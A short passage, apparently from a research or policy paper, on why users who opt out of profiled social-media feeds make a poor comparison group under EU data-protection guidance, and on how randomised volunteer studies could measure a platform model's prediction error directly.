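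People who choose a feed without profiling may be a poor comparison group, because they chose it themselves and may differ from other users. The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should not keep collecting and processing personal data to profile users while this option is on. A platform that follows this guidance may lack the recent features its model needs to make predictions about these users.

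Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by recruiting volunteers and randomly assigning them to keep a feature or switch it off, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the feed on X. If the volunteers consent, researchers could collect the same model inputs from everyone, train a model on those who kept the feature and test it on the rest. This would measure the error directly without the platform's internal logs, but only for people willing to volunteer and for features that users can switch off.
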